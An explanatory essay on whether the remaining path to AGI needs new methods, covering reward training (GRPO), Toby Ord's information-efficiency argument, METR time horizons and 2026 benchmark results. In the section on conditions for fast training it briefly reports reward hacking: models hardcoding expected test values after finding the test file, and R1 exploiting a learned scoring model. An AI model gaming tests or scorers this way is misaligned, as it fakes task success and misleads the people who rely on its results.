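# Whether the last part of the way to AGI needs new methods, and whether training will slow

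## The claim and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human. Nobody has a test for it that everyone accepts, but AI systems have clearly been getting closer quickly. On the best-known measure of progress, the length of task that a system can complete has doubled every few months. This growth is exponential, which means the length is multiplied by a fixed factor in each period instead of increasing by a fixed amount.

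Some forecasters accept this record and still doubt that the trend will run all the way to AGI. Their argument often comes as a single thought, roughly "the last part will be harder", but it has three premises in it, and each needs its own evidence:

1. Missing methods: some abilities that AGI needs lie beyond current training methods, however far companies scale those methods up.
2. Slow training: teaching the remaining abilities will take longer than today's training, which relies on short tasks that a computer can check automatically.
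3. An unknown limit: an exponential trend can flatten because of a limiting factor that nobody has identified. The exponential then turns out to have been the early part of an S-curve, which rises almost exponentially, bends, and levels off at a ceiling.

### How the premises come apart

Suppose the missing ability is learning itself. *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, compares its writer, who qualified for a driving licence after 50 supervised hours, with Waymo's self-driving system, which has covered more than 200 million miles and still makes odd mistakes. If current methods can never produce a learner as quick as a teenager, the missing-methods premise is true. But such a learner would train faster than today's models because it would need far fewer attempts, so the slow-training premise would fail once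 someone invented it.

Conversely, training could slow even if no new methods were needed. Perhaps current methods could teach a model to run a year-long biology project if it could attempt enough of them and get a score for each. But the experiments would still take a year, and AI cannot shorten that wait. The business site Inc. Russia raises this problem for physics, chemistry and biology.

An unknown limit could stop progress even if both of the other premises were false. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a blog essay mostly hostile to the S-curve argument, concedes that forecasters do not know why models improve in a regular way as companies add compute and data (the "scaling laws"), or whether this might stop.

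The unknown-limit premise shows that a slowdown is possible but gives no reason to expect one soon. Every exponential in the physical world ends, including those with decades left to run, so the premise fits a slowdown in 2045 as well as one in 2027. The other two premises do give a reason. If they are right, progress should weaken first on abilities that no automatic check can score, and this can be tested. The forum post *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* (2026) makes a forecast that might be wrong but includes a cause and a date. It predicts that the pace will probably drop in 2026 or 2027, once training on checkable tasks takes up a sizable share of spending on compute.

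The two premises also imply different changes in the trend. If a method is missing, general ability will level off, though scores in coding and mathematics may keep rising. Slower training alone would only reduce the rate of growth. If the doubling time goes from four months to twelve, growth is still exponential, but AGI comes later. The sceptic's case for a delay needs only one of the premises to be true.

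Not long ago, most researchers thought AGI would need new methods. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed 475 of them, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling current approaches would achieve AGI, according to *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026). The survey predates most of the progress described below. The article's headline is also somewhat out of date. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that by November 2026 its subject, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, expected an "intelligence explosion" in 2027 after all.

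### What counts as AGI

How far away AGI is depends a good deal on how it is defined. OpenAI's Charter, quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This requires less breadth (most work) but a higher standard (outperforming people) than "nearly all cognitive work at the level of a skilled human". It also explicitly requires autonomy, so a system that does excellent work under constant supervision would not qualify.

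Other definitions of AGI, several of which Musser describes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, change the answer by years in either direction. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues that generality and level of intelligence are separate dimensions, since a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. On that view, AGI arrived years ago and there is no last part of the way left. Joscha Bach, one of the first researchers to take up the term, wants a system that has read far less than a person and learns much better. By his standard, the premise that new methods are needed is almost true by definition, because current models get their abilities by reading far more than any human could.

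The standard of doing nearly all cognitive work falls between these two and leaves the question open, which is a reason to prefer it. Because this standard measures the work a system can do, poor sample efficiency (how much a learner improves per example or attempt) counts against a system only if it prevents the system from doing some of that work. It may well do so, for instance, in a job that nobody has recorded and that a newcomer has to learn in a few weeks.

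### Pretraining, reward training, compute and wall-clock time

Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of building a language model. The model goes through a very large body of text and predicts each next token, a unit of text about three quarters of an English word long. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the tokens that actually came next a little more probable. Nobody has to write tasks or mark answers, because the text already contains the right answer at every position. A model gets its breadth from this stage, because predicting all kinds of writing well takes grammar and a lot of knowledge about the world.

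Reward training comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it towards the attempts that an automatic check scores well. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The check might run a program against a set of tests or compare a number with the known solution. An episode is one complete attempt, from instruction to score. Feedback is much scarcer than in pretraining. Toby Ord points out in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* that a model may produce thousands or even millions of tokens before it receives a score. Somebody also has to build the tasks and the checks. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that the effort companies put into this is a sign that their models lack the core of human-like learning.

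Compute is the amount of calculation that training uses, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second complete about 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP in ten days. Ten thousand of the same chips do this in one day. Both runs use the same compute, and they cost the same if the hourly price per chip is the same.

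Wall-clock time is the calendar time that passes during training, and in that example it fell from ten days to one. Adding chips shortens it only when they can divide the work. The steps in an episode have to happen in order. A model debugging a program, for example, needs the result of one fix before it can choose the next. If an episode takes a week, ten times as many chips can run ten times as many episodes in that week, but each episode still takes a week. So slow training could hold back even a company with more money than it can spend.

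### The time horizon

Much of the dispute depends on one measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50% or 80%. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, and is explained in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.

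That curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes it. In its simplest form the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. An invented model with a 50% horizon of one hour would look like this:

| Human time for the task | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
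| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

The formula is p = 1 / (1 + t/h), where t is the human time and h is the 50% horizon. Real curves can be steeper or shallower, and fitting them takes one more parameter, a power to which t/h is raised. This model's curve crosses 50% at one hour and 80% at 15 minutes, and those times are its 50% and 80% horizons. If its successor has a curve of the same shape that crosses 50% at two hours, the horizon has doubled. The S-curve in the unknown-limit premise is usually a logistic function too, but it plots ability against calendar time. The curve in the table plots one model's success rate against human time, so it bends whether or not progress is slowing.

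A two-hour time horizon refers to how long tasks take a person; agents usually finish them much faster. That person is new to the project and therefore slower than the one who normally does the job. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance of success on each one. When METR ran GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours, on tasks of roughly that length, the model always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The tasks have clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check, so the time horizon mostly measures performance on the type of work that reward training suits best.

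### The position in late 2026

AI test scores have risen very fast in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like environments that come without instructions, and 99.9% with a setup that let it keep its reasoning between moves. In November an Anthropic mathematician published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859, that he had produced with the company's model Claude. Inc. Russia reports that independent technical checks had succeeded by the end of that month, though the institute offering the prize had not yet recognised the problem as solved.

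Progress is more mixed on work that is harder to check. Also in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays MIT Technology Review's account, some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff found none of the designs useful. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in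 AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that benchmarks badly overstate what AI can do in real research, and that the gap is widening.

People looking at the same systems disagree about how close they are to AGI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believes that the company has reached it, according to Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. A week earlier, Infobae's *Qué es la inteligencia artificial general* (2026) reported an estimate from OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, that the company was about 80% of the way there, with no scale to define the figure. ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI because the test environments are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world. After the Riemann proof, the AI researcher Yann LeCun asked why such a system still cannot learn to drive as a 17-year-old does,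 as NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) reports.

### The case that current methods are enough

The opposing view is that companies can reach AGI by scaling up what they already do, with AI systems taking on more and more of the research. The best argument for it is that scaling has kept working despite years of predictions that it would run out. An article in Transformer about the researchers betting against scaling finds little hard evidence that it will stop working soon. On this view, language models only have to become good enough at the work before anyone gets an alternative working, even if they don't learn as humans do.

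AI's help with AI research strengthens the case. METR spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR found that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data for the next twelve months, though it was not confident about this. If that holds, even a real gap in current methods might not last, since the same AI assistants could help close it. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* goes further and argues that a new method could arrive soon enough to make little difference to the date of AGI.

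Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence for the speed-up, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, shortened his timelines considerably after reading the report but still thinks that a shortage of compute for experiments could slow progress later. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, disputes the inference itself, arguing that a company could automate all of AI research and still not reach superintelligence. The caveat most relevant to the sceptics' argument is METR's own, that its index covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement. The sceptics already expect fast progress on such tasks, so the doubled pace counts against them only to the extent that those gains carry over to work that nobody can check quickly.

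## How training on checkable rewards works and why progress was fast

AI systems have improved fastest on work that a computer can check, largely because of how reward training works. The best-documented method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). The Chinese company DeepSeek then used it to train its reasoning model R1 and published the details in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The leading American companies say much less about their methods, so outsiders can't tell how closely these resemble GRPO. But all of these methods must turn a score into a change in the model, as GRPO does.

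### One update, step by step

Each update changes the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine what it writes. In GRPO it goes like this:

1. The model attempts the same task several times. It picks each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
2. A checker scores each attempt, in the simplest case 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one.
3. The training program compares each score with the group's average. The result is the attempt's advantage.
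4. The program shifts the weights so that the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage become more probable, and those in attempts with a negative advantage less probable.

The formula for the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the attempt's score, mean(r) is the group's average score, and std(r) is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread around that average.

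Suppose the model makes eight attempts and two succeed. The average score is 2/8, or 0.25. The two successes lie 0.75 above it and the six failures 0.25 below, so the standard deviation is √((2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²) / 8), about 0.43. Each success therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about 1.73, and each failure has −0.58. The update pushes three times as hard towards each success as away from each failure, but there are three times as many failures, so the advantages add up to zero.

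Eight attempts are a small sample, and a large change based on them could make training unstable. GRPO therefore gives no credit for moving probabilities outside a set range around their old values. It also subtracts a penalty that grows as the model moves further from a reference copy. DeepSeek replaced the reference copy every 400 steps, so the model could still change a lot over a whole run.

GRPO needs less compute than the older method, proximal policy optimisation, because it judges each attempt against the average of a group of attempts. Proximal policy optimisation instead trains a second network, usually about as large as the model itself, to predict how well an attempt will go.

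The method is crude in that it gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, whatever the token contributed to the result (*FIPO*, 2026). If a model makes a blunder early on, corrects it and still reaches the right answer, the update makes the blunder more likely too. Blunders are more common in failed attempts, so this evens out, but only over many attempts. Shao and colleagues also tried scoring each step of the reasoning, but this requires another model that can judge the steps.

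### Why some tasks teach nothing

The advantage depends entirely on differences within the group. For eight attempts it works out as follows:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none to score | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none to score |

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (The standard deviation is also zero, so programmers add a tiny constant to it to avoid dividing by zero.) The eight attempts have used compute, but their scores don't indicate how to change the model. The training program in *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) collects attempts with a nonzero advantage and updates the model only when it has enough of them. This keeps the updates useful but doesn't recover the compute used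 on the other attempts.

Tasks of medium difficulty can fail in the same way. *RePO* (2025) notes that the signal also weakens when a model's attempts become too similar, which often happens as GRPO training goes on. The standard remedy, according to *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026), is to make the choice of tokens more random. But this adds noise to each token separately, which doesn't necessarily lead the model to try a different approach.

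The model's success rate affects how many groups contain both successes and failures. If each attempt has a 25% chance of success, about 90% of groups of eight will contain both. At 1%, only about 8% will. Making 64 attempts per task, as Shao and colleagues did, raises that 8% to 47% but takes eight times as much compute. If the chance is one in a million, no practical group size will help.

Tasks also stop being useful as the model improves. A model that solves a problem in two of eight attempts today may solve it every time next month, and it then learns nothing more from practicing that problem. Companies therefore need a steady supply of new tasks that their models solve only some of the time.

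### The conditions for fast training

DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero improved quickly with this kind of training. The company took a pretrained model and applied only reward training, with no human-written solutions to imitate. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a difficult contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human contestant's.

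Reward training goes this fast when a task has an automatic checker and short episodes, programmers can reset and copy the environment (the task and the software the model works in), and the pretrained model already succeeds sometimes. Math problems with known answers meet all these conditions.

The checker matters most, since nobody could mark 5.3 million attempts by hand. Human judges also have biases, for instance about the length of an answer, and Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told Dwarkesh Patel in May 2025 that correct answers and software tests give a much cleaner signal. He added that models can cheat even on these, sometimes by finding the file that contains a test and writing the expected values straight into their code. Getting a good score without doing the task is called reward hacking.

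DeepSeek found reward hacking much harder to avoid when another model did the scoring. It had no rule for checking general helpfulness, so it trained a model to predict which answers people prefer. It used that model's scores only in the last 400 steps of R1's final stage of reward training, because longer training encouraged R1 to exploit the scoring model. R1-Zero, which was scored by fixed rules, could train for 10,400 steps.

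Short episodes let a model go through many attempts and updates in a day. An attempt at a mathematics problem ends when the model stops writing, and checking the answer takes almost no time. Software projects took longer to evaluate, so DeepSeek did little large-scale reward training on them, and R1 was not much better than the company's earlier model at software engineering. This obstacle did not last, given how quickly time horizons on software tasks have grown since.

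Resetting and copying matter because GRPO compares attempts that start from the same point. Making sixteen copies of a mathematics problem is trivial, and a programmer can duplicate the files of a software project almost as easily. A negotiation with a real customer can't restart from the same point, because the customer remembers the first attempt. A company can build a simulated customer, but the model will then learn whatever works on the simulation, which may not work on real customers.

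The occasional success has to come from pretraining. Douglas told Patel that older reinforcement learning systems spent a long time without success while learning the basic mechanics of their world. Programs that learned Go by playing themselves always had some signal, because one side wins every game. Language models mostly skip the long early stage without success because their pretraining data already covers so much about the tasks. DeepSeek's pretraining data held a lot of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. The company says this data enabled its model to produce plausible solutions for reward training to select from.

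### The gain from a small start

Progress was fast partly because companies were spending very little on reward training when it first worked well on language models. Patel, recalling a blog post by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, put the sum at about $1 million, compared with hundreds of millions for the pretrained model. Douglas explained that companies wanted to be sure of the algorithm before paying for a large run, and compared this to a space mission that does better to launch later with a faster ship. OpenAI then used ten times as much compute to train its second reasoning model, o3, as it had for its first, o1.

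Scaling up reward training is cheap at first but soon becomes expensive. Suppose pretraining costs $100 million and reward training $1 million. Ten times as much reward training raises the total from $101 million to $110 million, or 9%. Another tenfold increase raises it to $200 million, and a third to $1.1 billion. The first hundredfold increase less than doubles the total, so a company can manage it within a couple of years, but only once. After that, reward training can't grow much faster than the company's whole compute budget unless the company moves compute from other uses.

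*METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* forecasts, based on this reasoning, that the pace will drop in 2026 or 2027. The reasoning is a good argument that the compute used for reward training will grow more slowly. Whether abilities also grow more slowly depends on how much companies improve their algorithms and training tasks in the meantime.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, doubts that better training environments will speed up AI progress much. Companies have always moved effort towards whatever worked best, so past progress already includes the gains from such shifts, and the next one will probably continue the trend. But Redwood also notes that companies may have only recently started to take the quality of environments seriously, in which case most of the gain is still ahead and could offset some of the slowdown in compute.

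### The record on two hard tests

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, and its problems can take specialists weeks to solve. When it launched in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

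The two scores come from different sets of problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes the corrected version that Epoch published in June 2026, which has 43 problems in Tier 4 and fixes errors that had affected 42% of the whole benchmark. Some of the early failures may therefore have been correct answers that the checker rejected. But this can't explain much of the rise. If errors had made 42% of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a score of 5% on the full set would correspond to about 9% on the rest.

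ARC-AGI-3 gives a cleaner comparison over a shorter period. People can solve all of its environments. When it was released in March 2026, the best score was 0.50%, by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July. In September, Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize treats that score as the like-for-like figure. Astra's 99.9% came from a different harness.

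FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3 both suit reward training. A program can verify the answers to FrontierMath problems, and a computer can restart and copy an ARC-AGI-3 game as often as needed, so the sceptics would expect fast progress on both.

### How much of the progress came from reward training

R1-Zero gives the best evidence that reward training alone can produce a large gain, because DeepSeek started from a fixed pretrained model and changed nothing else. But the model also used more compute for each answer, because it learned to write much longer reasoning. Its score jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Taking the most common of its repeated answers to each question raised the AIME score further, from 77.9% to 86.7%, with no additional training.

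The split is harder to see in commercial models. According to SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o. By its account, all of OpenAI's gains for 18 months came from reward training and the other work that follows pretraining. That would be strong evidence for the power of reward training, but the claim comes from outside analysts, and the other work could include many things. SemiAnalysis also reports that Anthropic, xAI and especially Google gained significantly from larger pretraining runs, and that OpenAI has since fixed the problems with its own pretraining runs.

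Better pretraining, more reward training and longer reasoning at test time probably all contributed to the rise from 5% to 97.6% on FrontierMath and from 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, but nobody can work out from the published figures how much each contributed. Even a change of harness raised Astra's score by 37 percentage points.

People also disagree about whether reward training adds new abilities or makes existing ones more reliable. Patel raised a study from Tsinghua University in which pretrained models, given enough tries at a question, did as well as reward-trained versions. If that holds in general, pretraining limits what a model can learn to do through reward training, and the case that AGI needs new methods gets stronger. Douglas replied that the study used small amounts of reward training, and that DeepMind's programs for Go and chess had gone beyond human knowledge by learning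 from a clean reward.

For long tasks, the difference between reliability and ability shrinks. If a task has 50 steps and a model gets each step right 90% of the time, it completes the whole task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it succeeds about three times in five. A user would call that a new ability even if the model could already do every step.

Models tend to improve most on what the reward measures. During the reasoning-focused stage of R1's development, its AIME score rose from 59% to 74%, while its win rate on AlpacaEval, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers, rose only from 50% to 56%. In the final stage, DeepSeek added the reward for answers that people prefer. The AlpacaEval win rate then made its largest gain, from 62% to 88%, while the AIME score rose by less than two points.

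### What "sufficient effort" includes

If reward training improves whatever it targets, companies could in principle keep adding targets until they had covered everything. In a podcast after his interview with Patel, Douglas said that every problem domain tried so far with current methods had been "tractable with sufficient effort". He is in a position to know, and the record in mathematics and coding supports him. But his claim is hard to refute, because anyone can blame a failure on too little effort. Companies also naturally start with the domains that look most promising.

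Much of the effort is people building environments. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes a supply chain of companies that make them for particular skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. In the earlier interview, he had asked Douglas whether this meant spending a decade training models on one skill after another. Douglas saw a choice between paying experts to break a task into steps and reward each one, and paying for more compute so the model can keep trying until it earns the final reward. At the time, companies were spending far more on compute than on people.

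More compute can replace the experts only if the final reward is reliable and the model sometimes earns it. Douglas limited his claim in that conversation to tasks with a clean enough signal, and said there was no evidence that models could learn them as fast as people do. "Sufficient effort" can therefore mean a few weeks of work for a new type of programming problem, or years for a job in which even experts disagree about what a good result is.

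The cost of building environments would fall sharply if AI systems could do the work. Their ability to do it depends on whether building environments is one general skill or requires a deep understanding of each new domain. Someone who doesn't know what separates a good contract from a bad one can't write a checker for contracts, and the same is presumably true of a model. The closest evidence so far is discouraging. METR's staff found none of the models' designs for AI evaluations useful, and evaluations, like training environments, consist of tasks and ways to score them.

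## How much a model learns from each unit of reward training

In an October 2025 essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that reward training offers a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour than pretraining. If learning slows in proportion, the premise that training will be slow becomes much stronger.

### Bits per token and bits per attempt

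A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, an event with probability p carries log2(1/p) bits, so less likely events carry more information.

A language model picks each token from a list of 50,000 to 100,000. If it knew nothing about language, seeing the next token would give it about 16 bits of information. Once it has learned how common each token is, this falls to about 11 bits. Late in pretraining, the model can predict most tokens fairly well from the preceding text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain, which is what a model gets from seeing a token it had given a one in eight chance.

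He checked this figure against the size of GPT-4. He assumed the model had about 10^12 weights, which can store about 3 × 10^13 bits at about 30 bits each, and was trained on about 10^13 tokens. That makes 3 bits of storage per token. The match surprised him, but it is weak evidence because a trained weight may hold much less useful information than the 30 bits of memory it occupies.

An attempt that can only pass or fail gives far less. If the model's chance of success is p, a success carries log2(1/p) bits and a failure carries log2(1/(1 − p)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average, which is called the binary entropy:

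H(p) = p log2(1/p) + (1 − p) log2(1/(1 − p))

The slope of this function is log2((1 − p)/p), which is zero only when p is 1/2. At that point each outcome carries 1 bit, so a pass/fail attempt can give at most 1 bit on average.

| Chance of success | Bits from a success | Bits from a failure | Average bits per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.15 | 3.32 | 0.47 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |

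An attempt gives the same average amount of information at a 90% success rate as at 10%, and the same at 99% as at 1%. A model that succeeds 99% of the time therefore needs about twelve attempts to get one bit. This is a problem because many practical uses require a success rate above 99%, and reaching that rate means training on tasks that the model nearly always completes.

Dividing the information from an attempt by the attempt's length gives the information per token. The first version of DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on an AIME problem and the May 2025 version about 23,000, so Ord took 10,000 tokens as a reasonable minimum. At that length, the model gets at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than the 3 bits from late pretraining. Agents write much more. In its tests, METR allowed OpenAI's o3 about 16 million tokens per software task, including what it read, and Ord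 guessed that o3 wrote about a million of them. One bit per million tokens is three million times less than in late pretraining.

### What a bit is worth

Ord notes that his figures are upper limits on the information available, and that a model may learn less in either kind of training. Programmers can also score partial success, and a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32 bits, though he doubts that a model could use more than a few of them. Information also differs in value, since whether an attempt succeeded nearly always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board matters very little.

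The last caveat is very large. R1-Zero's 5.3 million attempts could provide at most 5.3 million bits about which answers were right, or about 660 kilobytes. Late pretraining provides as much in 1.8 million tokens, a little more text than two copies of *War and Peace*. Reward training raised the model's AIME score from 15.6% to 77.9%, a gain nobody would expect from pretraining on that much more text.

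So few bits can improve a model this much because they only have to select among methods it already knows. If a model knows eight ways to approach a problem, three bits are enough to identify the best one, while building a method from nothing would take far more. Ord's count is therefore a poor guide to how fast reward training can improve abilities that pretraining has already supplied in some form. It's more worrying for abilities that pretraining hasn't supplied, because a pass/fail score teaches them very slowly.

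### Depth and breadth

Ord explains the success of reward training differently. He suggests that it makes models very good at the tasks a company trains for, and that the shortage of information narrows their range of abilities. DeepMind's early systems became superhuman at individual Atari games, but training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. Its Go program couldn't even play tic-tac-toe. Pretraining covered thousands of subjects that nobody had specifically targeted, which is why the abilities of GPT-3 and GPT-4 surprised even the companies. Ord expects fewer such surprises as reward training takes over.

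Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested how far the gains from reward training spread to other tasks. They used reward training on two open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, with the same 48,000 mathematics problems, and both improved at mathematics. On many other tasks, one model improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to Qwen's training improved its programming but did not help on every task. These results partly fit Ord's hypothesis. The gains outside the training domain were unreliable, but reward training on mathematics did sometimes help with other tasks.

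The same experiment gives a reason to doubt his explanation. Cheng and colleagues also trained both models to imitate written solutions to mathematics problems. Imitation, like pretraining, provides information at every token, so if a lack of bits caused the narrowness, imitation should have preserved breadth better. Instead, Gemma got worse at everything outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse at most other tasks, though it improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. The narrow choice of problems seems to explain the narrowness better than the scarcity of bits does. If so, companies can make models improve more broadly by building more varied tasks, which is expensive but needs no new method.

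GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 is also some evidence against the hypothesis, since the games in that test are meant to be unfamiliar. The evidence is weaker because outsiders don't know how many similar games OpenAI used in training.

### Ten thousand times more training

Later in October 2025, Ord published a second essay, on the effects of scaling up reward training. He estimated that 10,000 times more reward training improves a model about as much as letting it use 100 times more compute on each answer. The compute a finished model uses to produce answers is called inference compute, and reasoning models use most of it to write longer reasoning.

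His main evidence was a pair of charts that OpenAI released with o1. One plots accuracy on AIME problems against training compute, and the other plots it against inference compute. The horizontal axes are logarithmic, so each tenfold increase takes up the same distance, and both cover a range of about 100 times. OpenAI removed the numbers from these axes, but the slopes are still visible. Using about 100 times more inference compute raised accuracy from roughly 20% to 80%, while the same increase in reward training raised it from roughly 33% to 66%. The training line is about half as steep, so matching the gain from 100 times more inference would take about 10,000 times more reward training.

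Similarly, a chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on AIME problems rising from about 26% to 88% as reward training grows by a factor of 10,000. OpenAI's comparisons of o1 with o3 are also consistent with this, since o1 had a tenth of o3's reward training and needed about three times as many tokens to do as well.

Ord then compared reward training with pretraining, where each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more compute. Other researchers had estimated that matching 100 times more training takes about 1,000 times more inference. If reward training needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, one more step of that size would take a million times more reward training. No company could pay for that, and Ord concluded that reward training would soon stop being cheap to scale.

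The million figure is much less certain than the 10,000 figure, and even the 10,000 depends heavily on a slope that Ord read off a chart. If the training line were two thirds as steep as the inference line, rather than half as steep, the 10,000 would become 1,000 and the million would become about 30,000. The charts also come from one company and mostly cover one type of mathematics problem. The comparison with pretraining is, as Ord said, an educated guess.

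### Why a constant handicap doesn't flatten the curve

Ord presented this poor scaling as a natural companion to the shortage of information. A reader of the essay replied that the two don't connect in the way he suggested. Suppose a score rises by b points whenever compute C grows tenfold:

score = a + b log10(C)

If a second method is k times less efficient, C units of compute achieve only what C/k units did before:

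score = a + b log10(C/k) = a − b log10(k) + b log10(C)

The last term is unchanged, so the slope is still b. With k at 10,000, the whole line is lower by 4b points. That is a serious handicap, but it stays the same size as compute grows, because each tenfold increase in compute adds b points, just as it does for the efficient method.

The slope falls only if the inefficiency grows during training. This could happen as the model's success rate approaches 100% and each attempt carries less information, or as the model overfits to a limited set of problems. It could also happen because attempts get longer. DeepSeek's chart of R1-Zero's training shows the average attempt growing almost linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000 over 8,000 steps.

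Suppose each attempt at step n is n tokens long. The compute for n steps is then proportional to 1 + 2 + … + n, which is about n²/2. The table compares the tokens written per attempt slot in the batch with those in a run where every attempt is 1,000 tokens long.

| Training steps | Total if attempts stay at 1,000 tokens | Total if attempts lengthen by 1 token per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 million | 0.5 million |
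| 10,000 | 10 million | 50 million |
| 100,000 | 100 million | 5 billion |

Ten times as many steps take ten times the compute if length stays fixed, and a hundred times if length grows in proportion to the number of steps. With that growth, a score that rises by b points for each tenfold increase in steps rises by only b/2 points for each tenfold increase in compute. More generally, if length grows as n^m, where n is the number of steps, the score rises by b/(m + 1) points for each tenfold increase in compute.

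Ord accepted that his theory did not have quite the right form to explain the charts, and worked out this halving himself as a partial fix. If it takes a million times more reward training to match the gain from 100 times more pretraining, the slope is one third as steep, and lengthening explains only a halving. The reader expected the true factor to end up between 1.5 and 2, partly because companies had so far found it cheaper to add compute than good tasks, and would balance the two as compute got more expensive.

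The extra tokens were useful, since R1-Zero's attempts got longer because longer reasoning earned more reward. A company can cap the length to limit the compute each training step uses, but the model then loses whatever it would have gained from reasoning for longer.

### Raising the level at which extra reasoning stops helping

Daniel Kokotajlo objected that 10,000 times more training can substitute for 100 times more inference only while extra inference still helps, and at some point it stops helping. In his view, the purpose of reward training is to raise that point. He asked whether xAI could take its model Grok 4 as it was before reward training, let it reason for 100 times longer, and match the finished model's results. If it couldn't, reward training had improved the model in a way that extra inference can't.

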